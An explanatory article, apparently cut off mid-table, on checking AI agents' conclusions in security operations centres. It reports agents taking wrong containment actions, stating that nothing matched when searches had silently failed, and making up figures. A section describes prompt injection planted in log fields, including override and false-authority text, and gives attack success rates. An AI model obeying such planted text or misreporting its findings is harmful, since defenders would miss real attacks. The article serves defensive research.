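# Hallucination detection for AI agents in security operations

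## What a security agent can get wrong, and where its conclusions are checked

Hallucination detection in security operations means checking an AI agent's conclusions about a possible attack before any person or software acts on them. The agent is a language model that chooses and runs searches over an organisation's records, then reaches a verdict. A hallucination here is any claim, inference or proposed action that seems plausible but has no support in the evidence. Research on text generation used the word more narrowly, for output that contradicts known facts or departs from the user's input. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) widened the definition because agents act as well as write. An error can begin when an agent plans, calls a tool, reads a result, stores a memory or passes a message to another agent, and later steps then build on it.

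A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people, processes and tools that monitor an organisation's computers and networks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides its work into detection, analysis and response. In detection, rules and sensors scan activity and raise an alert when something looks suspicious. The alerts and the logs behind them collect in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which analysts can search. Analysis begins with triage, where a junior analyst either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Response is what the team does about a confirmed attack, such as isolating a machine or resetting a password.

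Most alerts have no attack behind them, though estimates vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a multi-agent triage system, mentions tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites a false-positive rate near 99% from a qualitative study of analysts' views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), and 40–45% from industry reports. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count as false. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Whoever investigates such an alert has to find the local context to settle it.

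Security teams are starting to hand that search to agents. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on triage by asking only whether a given alert was a true or a false positive. They also set 25 fuller investigations, and the best model completed 8 of them without a wrong answer.

### One alert, from notice to verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small agent and started it with only an alert about a web server that read "Suspicious behaviour". They made up the alert and paired it with recorded logs from a staged attack. The agent could search 30 minutes of those logs, from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after.

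A fixed query first produced an overview of event counts, the detection rules that had fired most often and the busiest network addresses. The model then planned its searches. It could pick up to four ready-made database queries and write one of its own, and it had to include a keyword search of the plain-text logs. Ordinary code ran the searches and returned at most five rows per database query. A second call to the model summarized the results, and a third gave a verdict based on that summary. The verdict could be malicious, benign, uncertain or a request for further investigation, in which case the agent repeated the loop, at most once.

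In the run that Eilertsen and colleagues show, the summary listed 286 failed logins to one account, "daryl", all from the address 127.0.0.1. The model judged the activity malicious with a confidence of 0.9, and its first recommended step was to reset daryl's password. The model wrote the 0.9 itself, so it is not a measured probability.

Detecting the attack depended mostly on the searches. Given only the alert and the overview, four models (GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B) never called the attack malicious in 100 runs each. With the searches, they called it malicious in 81 to 100 of 100 runs. All these runs replayed the same attack, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would perform on others.

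Jajodia and colleagues' agent follows a looser loop of thought, action and observation. In a port-scanning case, where an intruder tries one network port after another to find open ones, the agent opened a command shell and ran a packet-analysis tool on the captured traffic. The output showed repeated connection attempts from one machine to many ports on another, and the agent used this to plan its next command. Here too, a model call condenses the tool output before the agent reads it.

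### Four errors

Suppose the summary of the web-server alert had added that one login succeeded after the 286 failures, although no log line records such a login. Eilertsen and colleagues' design would not catch this invented fact, because the model call that gives the verdict reads the summary and not the logs. Their prompt tells the model not to invent data, but that instruction doesn't check the output. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) found the same error in a related task, writing network detection rules, where models put unrelated IP addresses into the rules. According to the paper, a model may copy the example addresses that often appear in sample exploit code, or reuse addresses from rules it has memorised.

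Misinterpreting a true fact is a different problem. The 286 failures were real, but 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so the attempts reached the login service from software on the same server. That software could have been a web application passing on an outsider's guesses, or a forgotten scheduled job with an expired password. The count alone isn't enough to tell which. In this case, the attack was real and the verdict was correct.

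*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a similar inference was wrong. A Windows machine ran a scheduled task named `\clear_logs`, which started a file named `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat` with system-level rights. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the task's name as the most damning evidence of an attack, and GPT-5 inferred from the file's name that it deleted security logs. Both the task and the file existed, but the data's distributors had labelled the activity benign.

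The agent can also dismiss an alert after too little searching. For example, it might search half an hour of logs for "failure" when the server's log lines read "Failed password". The search runs correctly and finds no lines, so the agent closes the alert as benign. The agent has invented nothing, but the empty result shows only that the search term didn't appear in that half-hour, which isn't enough to conclude that nothing happened. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents dismissed real attacks far more often after empty searches. They distinguish these from failed searches, where the server returned an error. An agent that confuses the two may treat a broken query as evidence that nothing happened.

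Finally, an agent can identify the threat correctly and still do harm in response. The printed summary of the web-server alert listed 127.0.0.1 as an indicator of compromise, a trace that helps defenders recognise the attack elsewhere. Response software that blocked every listed address would cut the server off from its own services. Eilertsen and colleagues' agent could only make recommendations, so this did not happen. Agents that can act do make this sort of mistake. In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of 40 simulated incidents, although it had correctly identified the threat.

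A team of agents can diagnose an incident correctly and still act on the wrong target. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the analyst agent identified the gateway vpn-gw-2 as compromised and objected when the lead agent contained vpn-gw-1. The lead kept vpn-gw-1 as its target, and the analyst's final record named vpn-gw-2 in its narrative but vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained host.

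### Where a check can sit

The smallest thing to check is a single claim. A checker takes "286 failed logins for daryl", finds the log lines and counts them. It would catch the invented successful login but pass the `\clear_logs` verdict, because the facts there were right. Anand and colleagues compared the models' stated reasoning with the logs for the 19 false positives that at least four of their five models shared. In 18 of them, the models had relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks.

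A reviewer can check whether all the evidence together supports the verdict. The reviewer may be the same model, another model or a person, and could point out that a name is weak evidence, or that a scheduled job would explain the failed logins equally well. But if the reviewer sees only what the agent retrieved, any evidence the keyword search missed, such as the failed logins, will be missing from the review too.

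Catching a poorly chosen search keyword requires checking the trace, the ordered record of the agent's searches, results, stated reasoning and decisions. The trace also shows where a mistake entered. If the raw results were right but the summary was wrong, the agent made the mistake when summarizing, and a better query would not help. However, traces are long, and a reader has to work out which of many searches mattered.

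The last place to check an agent's conclusion is when it requests an action. An action gate, which is software outside the model, can apply a fixed rule that refuses to block 127.0.0.1, whatever reasoning came with the request. If someone wrote a rule for it, the gate could also compare the host the agent proposes to contain with the host the evidence implicates. Action gates usually don't check dismissals, because closing an alert changes nothing on the network. To guard against wrong dismissals, a team has to treat "close this alert" as an action with its own conditions.

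### Measuring the errors

On a hypothetical day with 400 alerts, 20 come from an attack. The agent escalates 40 alerts, of which 15 are from the attack and 25 are benign. It dismisses the other 360, including 5 from the attack.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | escalated attack alerts ÷ all escalated alerts | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| Recall | escalated attack alerts ÷ all attack alerts | 15/20 = 75% |
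| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.50 |
| False-negative rate | dismissed attack alerts ÷ all attack alerts | 5/20 = 25% |
| Investigation load | escalated alerts ÷ all alerts | 40/400 = 10% |

The false-negative rate is 100% minus recall. F1 combines precision and recall in one number and is low whenever either is low. It also weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, which few security teams would accept, so it should be reported with the false-negative rate.

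Accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are rare. The agent above decided 92.5% of alerts correctly, but an agent that dismissed all 400 would score 95%. Tsegai and colleagues give the same warning about investigation load, which falls to zero for a system that dismisses everything. At the other extreme, when Eilertsen and colleagues ran their agent on a quiet half-hour with no attack, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs. It made no false accusations but left every alert for an analyst to review.

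Checks that change decisions also need to be measured by net correction, which is the number of wrong decisions a check corrects minus the number of right decisions it makes wrong. A reviewer who corrects 10 decisions and makes 12 wrong has a net correction of −2, so the team would do better without that reviewer.

A working SOC can measure precision because an analyst opens every escalated alert and learns whether it deserved attention. Recall is harder to measure because a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues note, and a wrong dismissal looks the same as a right one in the SIEM. On the invented day, 5 of the 360 dismissals were missed attacks. A supervisor who re-read 20 dismissals chosen at random would have about a 75% chance of picking none of those five. Even if the sample included one, the supervisor might not recognize it without repeating the agent's search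 with better terms.

Missed attacks are hard to study. Even though they knew the right answers, Anand and colleagues confined their error analysis to false positives, partly because a model that misses an attack often produces no output to examine. Sometimes a miss is discovered later because of the damage it caused; *CORTEX* cites the breach at the retailer Target as a case of overlooked signals. Researchers can measure misses by replaying recordings of staged attacks, where they know which events belong to the attacker, but the false-negative rate may be different on a real network.

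### A check on 1,000 conclusions

How much a check helps depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and 50 are wrong. A check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and people review whatever it flags. It flags 40 wrong conclusions and 95 right ones, 135 in all. Of the 865 it passes, 10 are wrong. The check lowers the error rate among unreviewed conclusions from 5% to about 1.2%, but about 70% of its flags are mistaken.

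Now give the same check a better agent, with only 5 wrong conclusions in 1,000.

| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 5 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Right conclusions flagged | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 4% |
| Flags to review for each error found | about 3 | about 26 |
| Error rate before the check | 5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate among conclusions passed | about 1.2% | about 0.1% |
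| Net correction if every flag reversed the verdict | −55 | about −96 |

The check has not changed, but the reviewer now reads about 26 flagged conclusions to find one error, and most people would start to skim well before then. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes the check still catches 80% of errors. The few errors a good agent makes are probably the hard ones, and a check may well catch a smaller share of them.

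The last row shows why a check that is good enough to flag a verdict may not be good enough to overrule it. If every flag reversed the verdict, the first agent's wrong conclusions would rise from 50 to 105. Reversal reduces errors only when more than half of the flags are correct. For an agent with error rate e, this requires 0.8e > 0.1(1 − e), so this check should overrule the agent only if the agent is wrong more than one time in nine.

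An overall error rate also doesn't show which kinds of error remain. Suppose the 50 wrong conclusions are 45 false alarms and 5 missed attacks. A check that flags 40 of the false alarms and none of the missed attacks catches 80% of the errors and lowers the error rate among passed conclusions to the same 1.2%, but it leaves all five attacks in closed alerts.

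## Checking each claim against the logs

In a claim check, software splits an agent's conclusion into single claims and pairs each with the log record the agent cited for it. It then tests whether the record exists and whether it supports the claim. The software blocks claims that fail or returns them to the agent. Claim checks work well for claims that something happened. They work less well for dismissals, which often depend on something being absent from the logs, and for claims that rest on records the attacker partly wrote.

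### From a conclusion to single claims

A single claim is a statement that a checker can mark right or wrong on its own. "After 286 failed logins, daryl logged in and cleared the logs" contains a count, a successful login, a deletion and an order of events. If the count is right but the login never happened, one mark for the whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. Splitting the sentence can lose the order of events, because "after" relates two records and neither record contains that relation. The order therefore has to be a separate claim with both records attached.

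The agent has to supply its citations as it writes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which deals with money-laundering alerts, requires the model to cite at least one numbered piece of evidence in every paragraph of its explanation and to list contradicting or missing evidence separately. The system then checks that each cited item was in the evidence the model received, and that amounts, dates and the order of events match that evidence. If a check fails, the system identifies the error, such as a total that conflicts with a particular record, and the model writes a corrected version.

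If the system sends a claim back and tells the model only that record 5120 doesn't exist, the model may keep the claim and cite a different record number. The revised claim therefore needs the full check, including whether the record supports the claim, and the team needs to limit the number of attempts. Once the limit is reached, the system can delete the claim, but a person or program must then reconsider the verdict, which may have depended on it.

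### Three kinds of tester

Exact lookup is ordinary code that extracts the addresses, times, record identifiers and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) from a claim and searches the logs for them. It gives the same answer every time, and persuasive wording in the report doesn't change the result. It can also count log entries to check a total such as "286 failed logins", which no single line can support. In *Beyond the Syntax*, automatic tests were enough to find non-existent IP addresses and references to unrelated software vulnerabilities in detection rules, but subtler errors needed human evaluation. Lookup also rejects some true claims, such as when the agent gives a local time and the log uses UTC.

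The second tester is a model trained on labeled pairs of texts to judge whether one text supports another. It returns a score for each new pair. It can match "daryl failed to log in" with "Failed password for daryl", which a search for identical wording would miss. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* describes a commercial scorer of this kind, which compares each output with a reference text and rejects or flags anything below a threshold. AWS advises a higher threshold for safety-critical uses but gives no error rates. A team would have to measure those on its own logs, because a model trained on ordinary prose may misjudge a firewall record whose meaning depends on the single word "DENY".

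An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the evidence, the conclusion and instructions for assessing them. It's the only one of these testers that can assess whether several facts together support the conclusion, and AWS recommends it for complex chains of reasoning. In the same guidance, AWS warns against relying on the model that wrote an output to report its own uncertainty, since it can sound confident about content it invented.

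A separate judge can also make mistakes. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws, warns that the report under review may bias the judge and that invented claims can be hard to recognise without checking the code. Its verifier therefore traces the suspected flaw through the program and, where possible, runs a test exploit in isolation. The equivalent for a security alert is to give the judge the raw records as well as the agent's account of them.

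### A conclusion of four claims

Suppose the agent calls the web-server alert malicious and gives four claims as its reasons. The first comes from the run described earlier. The other three, and their records, are made up for this example. The table gives the result each tester should produce by design, not a measured result.

| Claim | What the logs contain | Exact lookup | Support model | LLM judge |
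|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 286 logins for daryl failed, all from 127.0.0.1 | 286 matching lines | Passes | Passes if code supplies the count | Passes if code supplies the count |
| 2. A login for daryl succeeded at 14:07 (record 5120) | No record 5120 | Fails | Has no record to score | May pass if it sees only the agent's summary |
| 3. The firewall allowed a connection from 203.0.113.9 at 14:09 (record 5188) | Record 5188, with the same time and address, but the action is "blocked" | Passes unless the code also compares the action | Should fail | Should fail |
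| 4. A script named clear_logs ran with full system rights at 14:10 (record 5203) | Exactly that | Passes | Passes | Passes as a fact, may be questioned as proof |

Looking up identifiers doesn't catch the mistake in the third claim, because the record number, time and address are all real and only the word for the action is wrong. If the software first turns the claim into fields for source, time and action, code can compare the action with the log too. This only works for fields the designers thought to include.

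The fourth claim is true, so every tester passes it. But a script with that name could be destroying evidence, or it could be freeing up disk space every afternoon. The mistake is concluding from this fact that there was an attack, and only a judge asked whether the facts establish an attack could notice it. Even that judge may often miss it. Anand and colleagues found that models relied heavily on names like this one in the false positives they shared, and a judge built on a similar model may do the same.

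Without the second and third claims, the only evidence for the conclusion is the failed logins from the server's own address and a script with a suggestive name. Both remaining claims are true, but they are weak grounds for calling the alert malicious. A system that deleted the claims that failed the check but kept the verdict would give the analyst a report whose claims are true but don't justify its conclusion.

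### How much error claim checking removes

In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) built a claim check into a system that writes incident reports. Earlier models by the same team turn the logs into a graph of which processes touched which files and connections, estimate which stage an attack has reached, and choose a response. Another module picks out the events, times and reasons that most influenced those decisions. The language model LLaMA-2-13B then writes the report from this material rather than from the raw logs, with instructions to avoid unsupported claims.

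The check splits the report into claims and compares each with the facts in the evidence. It computes a faithfulness score:

F = supported claims ÷ all claims

If F is below 0.8, the system writes the report again.

Phan and colleagues ran automated attacks alongside benign activity on a four-zone test network and averaged the results over ten runs. DeepFaith's reports scored 0.92. The same language model scored 0.68 with a plain prompt and 0.75 with a prompt to reason in steps, and a fixed template scored 0.72. In an analysis of 200 reports, the rate of hallucinated events, meaning claims that matched nothing in the evidence, was 6.1% for DeepFaith and 21.4% for the plain prompt.

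Most of this improvement came from organising the evidence into clear fields and telling the model to stay within them. With verification and rewriting switched off, the score was still 0.86, so the check reduced unsupported claims from 14% to 8%. With other models, the scores ranged from 0.84 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.90 for Falcon3-7B. All of these are small models by current standards.

The 0.92 is probably too high, because the same score is used to choose which reports to rewrite and to evaluate the result. If the matching step wrongly accepts a claim, that claim counts as supported both times. The template's results are a reason to check that step. A template copies values directly from the evidence, so it should produce almost no unsupported claims, yet 28% of its claims counted as unsupported while its rate of hallucinated events was only 5.2%. The matcher may have missed correct claims,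 or the template's fixed wording may have added claims that the evidence didn't contain. Phan and colleagues do not explain the gap.

The evidence can also be wrong. In the worked example, the earlier models assigned a 78% probability to "lateral movement", the stage where an attacker spreads from one machine to others. If that estimate had been wrong, a report repeating it would still have been faithful to the evidence.

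Averaging over a whole report can also let false claims through. In the same case, a report with a score of 0.83 passes, although about one claim in six has no support. If the invented login is the only false claim among the four about the web server, the score is 3/4, or 0.75, and the report fails. Adding a fifth claim that correctly names the server raises the score to 4/5, which meets the threshold, so the report passes with the invented login still in it. Blocking each failed claim separately avoids this.

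#### Citations and grades

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) made the language model cite its evidence with every answer. Fixed queries first condensed the logs into summaries, such as a list of user names with the addresses they logged in from. For each question, the model received the seven most relevant summaries. Its response had to end with one line giving the answer and another naming the summaries that materially supported it.

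Eight models were tested on 129 questions about 17 recorded malware infections. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the reference answers on average, DeepSeek V3 found 89% and GPT-5.2 found 68%. In one infection, the intrusion alerts gave the address of the infected machine but not its user. Login records connected that address to a user, and download records showed that the machine at that address fetched a script from an outside server. The conclusion that this user's machine fetched the script is correct, though no single record contains it. A checker that requires a single record to support each claim would reject this conclusion, so the checker has to accept claims supported by several records that share an address.

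On 42 questions whose answers were spread across several summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of the answer items and GPT-5.2 found 52%. When the answer was a list, Claude cited two or more summaries 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2. The models supplied these citations themselves, and the figures don't show whether each cited summary supported the answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 listed known Microsoft addresses as possible control servers for the malware. An exact lookup would not catch this error because the addresses were in the logs.

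Cadet and colleagues also replayed one staged attack on a Windows network. Every attack step the models reported had happened, and the best two models found 25 of the 26 steps. However, the team had developed its queries for the attack types in the test and validated them against known attack data. A SOC facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't have queries so well suited to it.

A different approach is automated grading, in which a model assesses the quality of a finished report. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One item is whether the report gives evidence, with its source, for each observation. In their system, MESSALA, a language model grades each item quickly, grades it again after working out what to look for in that particular report, and then combines the two assessments.

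The researchers compared MESSALA's grades with those of experienced practitioners on 50 reports, 40 of them real and 10 written by a model. The correlation reached about 0.6 with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. That accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.6 squared), which is hardly enough to let the grader approve reports on its own. Simpler graders did worse. Quick grading alone gave almost every report high marks, while detailed grading alone was often too harsh about minor faults.

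One report attributed some odd network traffic to maintenance. The quick grader accepted this, partly because the report gave the hours of the work. MESSALA flagged that nothing linked the traffic to the maintenance. The clear_logs claim needs the same kind of objection. But Okada and colleagues' system reads the report without the logs behind it, so a well-described invented record could still earn a good grade. All 40 real reports also classed the alert as benign, so the comparison can't show whether the grader would detect a report that wrongly classed a real attack as benign.

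### When the evidence is missing

An agent can't cite a log line for the claim "no login succeeded." It can only attach the search that found nothing, and that search may have missed some of the logs the agent treats as searched.

In one infection studied by Cadet and colleagues, a query returned only the ten highest-ranked values in each field. The attacker used at least eleven control servers, so the results given to the model left out at least one. A false claim that there were only ten would have matched the retrieved evidence.

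A search can also fail without showing an error. The database might reject a query while the connecting software returns an empty list, or a server might have stopped sending its logs the day before. The agent sees zero rows in both cases. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how agents respond when their tools malfunction. The agents noticed 91.3% of explicit error messages (936 trials) but only 58.8% of plausible but wrong values (374 trials).

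*SilentProbe* (2026) studied the problem outside security, in web services that agents use as tools. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with a response containing zero rows. The agents tried another search term in 11 of these and never recovered a result. In some runs they tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service recognised only "it". In 41% of cases, silent failures led the agent to state falsely that no matches existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In another 12%, the agent made up a figure.

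An incomplete result may be harder to notice than an empty one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited tools that connect agents to scientific databases and found that many failures involved the amount or scope of the information returned. The paper uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where the agent then treats a partial response as sufficient and turns it into a confident claim.

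#### Testing a claim of absence

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier work in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing data after a tool failed. It also points out that a search tool can't detect when it has missed something that exists. So a flag would reveal a rejected query but not a badly chosen search term.

For each search, software outside the model could record whether the query ran, which machines and times it covered, whether it cut off any results, and when each log source last delivered a record. The software would accept a claim that something is absent from the logs only if these records showed that the search was complete. It could also run a control search for something that should be there, such as any login record.

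A control search works better on busy logs. If a source normally delivers ten lines in half an hour, and the lines arrive independently, about one half-hour in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰) will be empty by chance. If it normally delivers two, about one in seven will be. Real logs tend to arrive in bursts, so chance gaps are more common than this. For a quiet source, a scheduled test message every few minutes would give the checker something to look for.

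None of this shows that the agent searched for the right thing. *GroundEval* (2026) tests that directly with questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. To pass, the agent must answer correctly and have looked in the right places, which code checks by comparing its searches with a list. A SOC could use similar lists for its alerts, so that a login alert can't be closed until the agent has searched for both failed and successful logins on the affected machine. Someone would have to write and maintain a list for each type of alert.

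*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence for checking searches as well as answers. Its agents extracted values from datasheets. In 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experimenters withheld tools the agent needed to find or cross-check a value, then inserted an acceptable value into the answer. Comparing values flagged none of the runs, while checking which tools had run flagged all of them. The tool check fails if the agent uses the right tools on the wrong document. In security operations, an agent could similarly complete a search of the wrong machine's logs, so the checker should also compare the machine in the query with the machine in the alert.

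The simplest safeguard for dismissals is not to count an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert. Tsegai and colleagues tell their judge that a dismissal should rest on a positive explanation of why the activity is benign, or on an alert whose own content shows no sign of an attack.

### When the attacker wrote the evidence

Some log fields contain text chosen by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage, where anyone requesting a file chooses the file name in the request and the text that identifies their software. The log records both word for word. An attacker can use such fields for prompt injection, planting text that the model may follow as an instruction.

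Claim checking can make this worse. Suppose the planted text states that the security team approved the activity, and the agent reports that the log records an approval. Exact lookup finds the record and the words, the support model gives a high score because the text matches the claim, and an LLM judge may accept the text as true. None of these checks considers who could have written the field. Text from a visitor can support a claim about what the visitor sent, but a claim of approval needs a record that the visitor couldn't write, such as an entry in the organisation's own change log.

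#### Results on gpt-4o-mini

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how well such text works on gpt-4o-mini. They tested 48 conditions, combining four classes of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks (labelling each log entry, summarising it or recommending a response). For each condition, they generated 200 synthetic log entries and planted text in the 120 malicious ones.

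In a direct override, the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions. With false authority, the attacker poses as someone in charge. Imitated structure copies the format of trusted output, so that the log entry seems to have ended and a verdict seems to follow. Disguised text looks like encoded or system-generated content. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or recommended no action.

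The first defence put each untrusted field inside labelled tags and stated in the prompt that the contents were data, not instructions. The table shows success rates before and after this change.

| Class of attack | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 5% | 9% → 4% |
| False authority | 68% → 15% | 49% → 44% | 34% → 11% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 17% | 96% → 75% | 39% → 37% |
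| Disguised text | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Separation helped a lot against false authority when the model assigned labels or recommended responses. It did little against imitated structure, perhaps because the tags were also text in the prompt. Averaged over all tasks and classes, separation lowered the attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a keyword filter lowered it to 13.2%, and combining separation with a fixed set of permitted outputs lowered it to 11.8%.

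The averages understate the risk because they include two classes of attack that rarely worked, and an attacker would choose one that did. With fixed outputs, false authority still produced a benign label in 33% of cases, and imitated structure corrupted 38% of summaries. A defence can also lower the average while making one attack more effective. The 33% for false authority is more than double the rate with separation alone, and Pandey and Bhujang put the sampling error at about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance.

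The results for summaries are a serious problem for agents like Eilertsen and colleagues', where the model call that gives the verdict reads only a summary. With no defence, imitated structure never led the summarising model to write an explicit benign label, but 96% of the summaries left out the attack, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. A summary that omits an attack can pass a claim check because it may contain no false statement. Catching omissions requires starting from the evidence and checking that the summary covers it. For instance, code could confirm that the summary mentions every high-severity detection rule that fired.

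#### LLM judges and newer models

Pandey and Bhujang did not test a judge that reviews another model's conclusion, but a judge that reads the raw logs also reads the text planted in them. Suppose an attack fools the first model 15% of the time and the judge 15% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 2% of attacks fool both. If the same texts fool both models, 15% of attacks succeed against both and the judge adds no protection. When the judge is a copy of the first model and reads the same fields, the rate is likely to be closer to 15% than to 2%.

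In a related test of more recent models, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted instructions in cloud logs and other records, then asked eight models to investigate. The models acted as debugging agents that could issue commands, so the results do not directly measure triage. The test software intercepted the commands before they ran. Each model received all 32 planted texts five times, for 160 trials per model.

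Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command. Claude Opus 4.6 issued it in 8.8% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials, compared with none of 50 trials on clean logs. Recognising the attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified planted text as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

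Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything brought the rate below 2% for every model except Llama. That instruction helps much less in triage, where the attacker wants to change the report itself.

Shah also tried commercial filters that scan text for prompt injection. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none. Both detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Scanning each untrusted field separately may therefore work better, although Shah didn't test that as a defence.

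Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, propose a similar approach, in which SIEM rules detect known kinds of planted text, move it into a separate field and remove the instructions, while keeping the details an investigator would need. A language model then checks the cleaned alert for further signs of manipulation. That model still reads any planted text the rules miss, so it could be manipulated in the same way as the agent it protects.

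Exact lookup can help here without interpreting the text. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any benign judgment. Code could compare those fields with a list of fields that outsiders can write to, and reject any dismissal that depends on them. Some harmless activity, such as a scan by the company's own testing tool, may be identifiable only from the text the tool sends. Analysts would have to investigate those alerts unless another record confirmed the scan, which would add to their workload.

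## Asking the agent to review its own conclusion

An agent can get every fact right and still reach the wrong verdict. The remedy that needs the least computation is self-review, in which the model that reached the verdict criticises its own answer and may change it. This takes a few extra model calls and no second model. But when researchers tried two forms of self-review on security alerts with GPT-4.1, each changed about five right decisions to wrong ones for every wrong one it corrected.

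### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) runs three prompts on one model. The first asks for an answer, the second for feedback that identifies a specific fault and suggests a fix, and the third for a new answer that uses the feedback. The last two steps repeat, with every earlier draft and comment still in the prompt, until the model finds nothing more to change or the process reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the paper's tests.

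The method worked well where a draft could be improved in many ways. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Its score on maths problems barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models mostly failed to detect their mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain on maths rose to more than 5% when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

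Chain-of-Verification replaces open criticism with questions. In the method's original form, described by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model

1. drafts an answer,
2. writes questions that would test the facts in the draft,
3. answers those questions, and
4. rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

The third step has several versions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt with the draft in view, so it may repeat the draft's mistakes. In the factored version, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft. When the model used, Llama 65B, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it was right about 70% of the time when asked about each name separately. Open questions worked better than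 yes/no questions, which ChatGPT tended to answer "yes" whether or not the fact was true.

With the draft hidden, the number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Losing about a third of the correct names may be acceptable in a list, but in triage each correct decision lost is a missed attack or a false alarm.

In the web-server alert with daryl's failed logins, a Self-Refine reviewer might attribute the failures to a scheduled job and change the verdict to benign, although the attack was real. With Chain-of-Verification, the model might generate a question about which jobs on the server log in as daryl. The answer isn't in its training data, so it has to search the logs or guess. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that,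 without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers.

### Five approaches on 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that tests how well agents investigate alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged attack into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Each test began with one alert and no other evidence. The agent could search for related alerts, look up records about a user or address, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and identify machines. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert. An existing procedure had labeled the alerts by matching them to the recorded attack events, and any alert without a match counted as benign. The agent never saw these labels.

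The sample had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attack-related. GPT-4.1 investigated every alert once with each of five approaches:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three tool calls and decides in one pass.
- **ReAct** uses the result of each search to choose the next, with up to five calls.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its decision, with up to seven calls.
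- **Chain-of-Verification** investigates, then asks and answers checking questions before revising, with up to ten calls.

The table shows the final results. Some of the counts are worked out from the published rates and totals.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
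| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |

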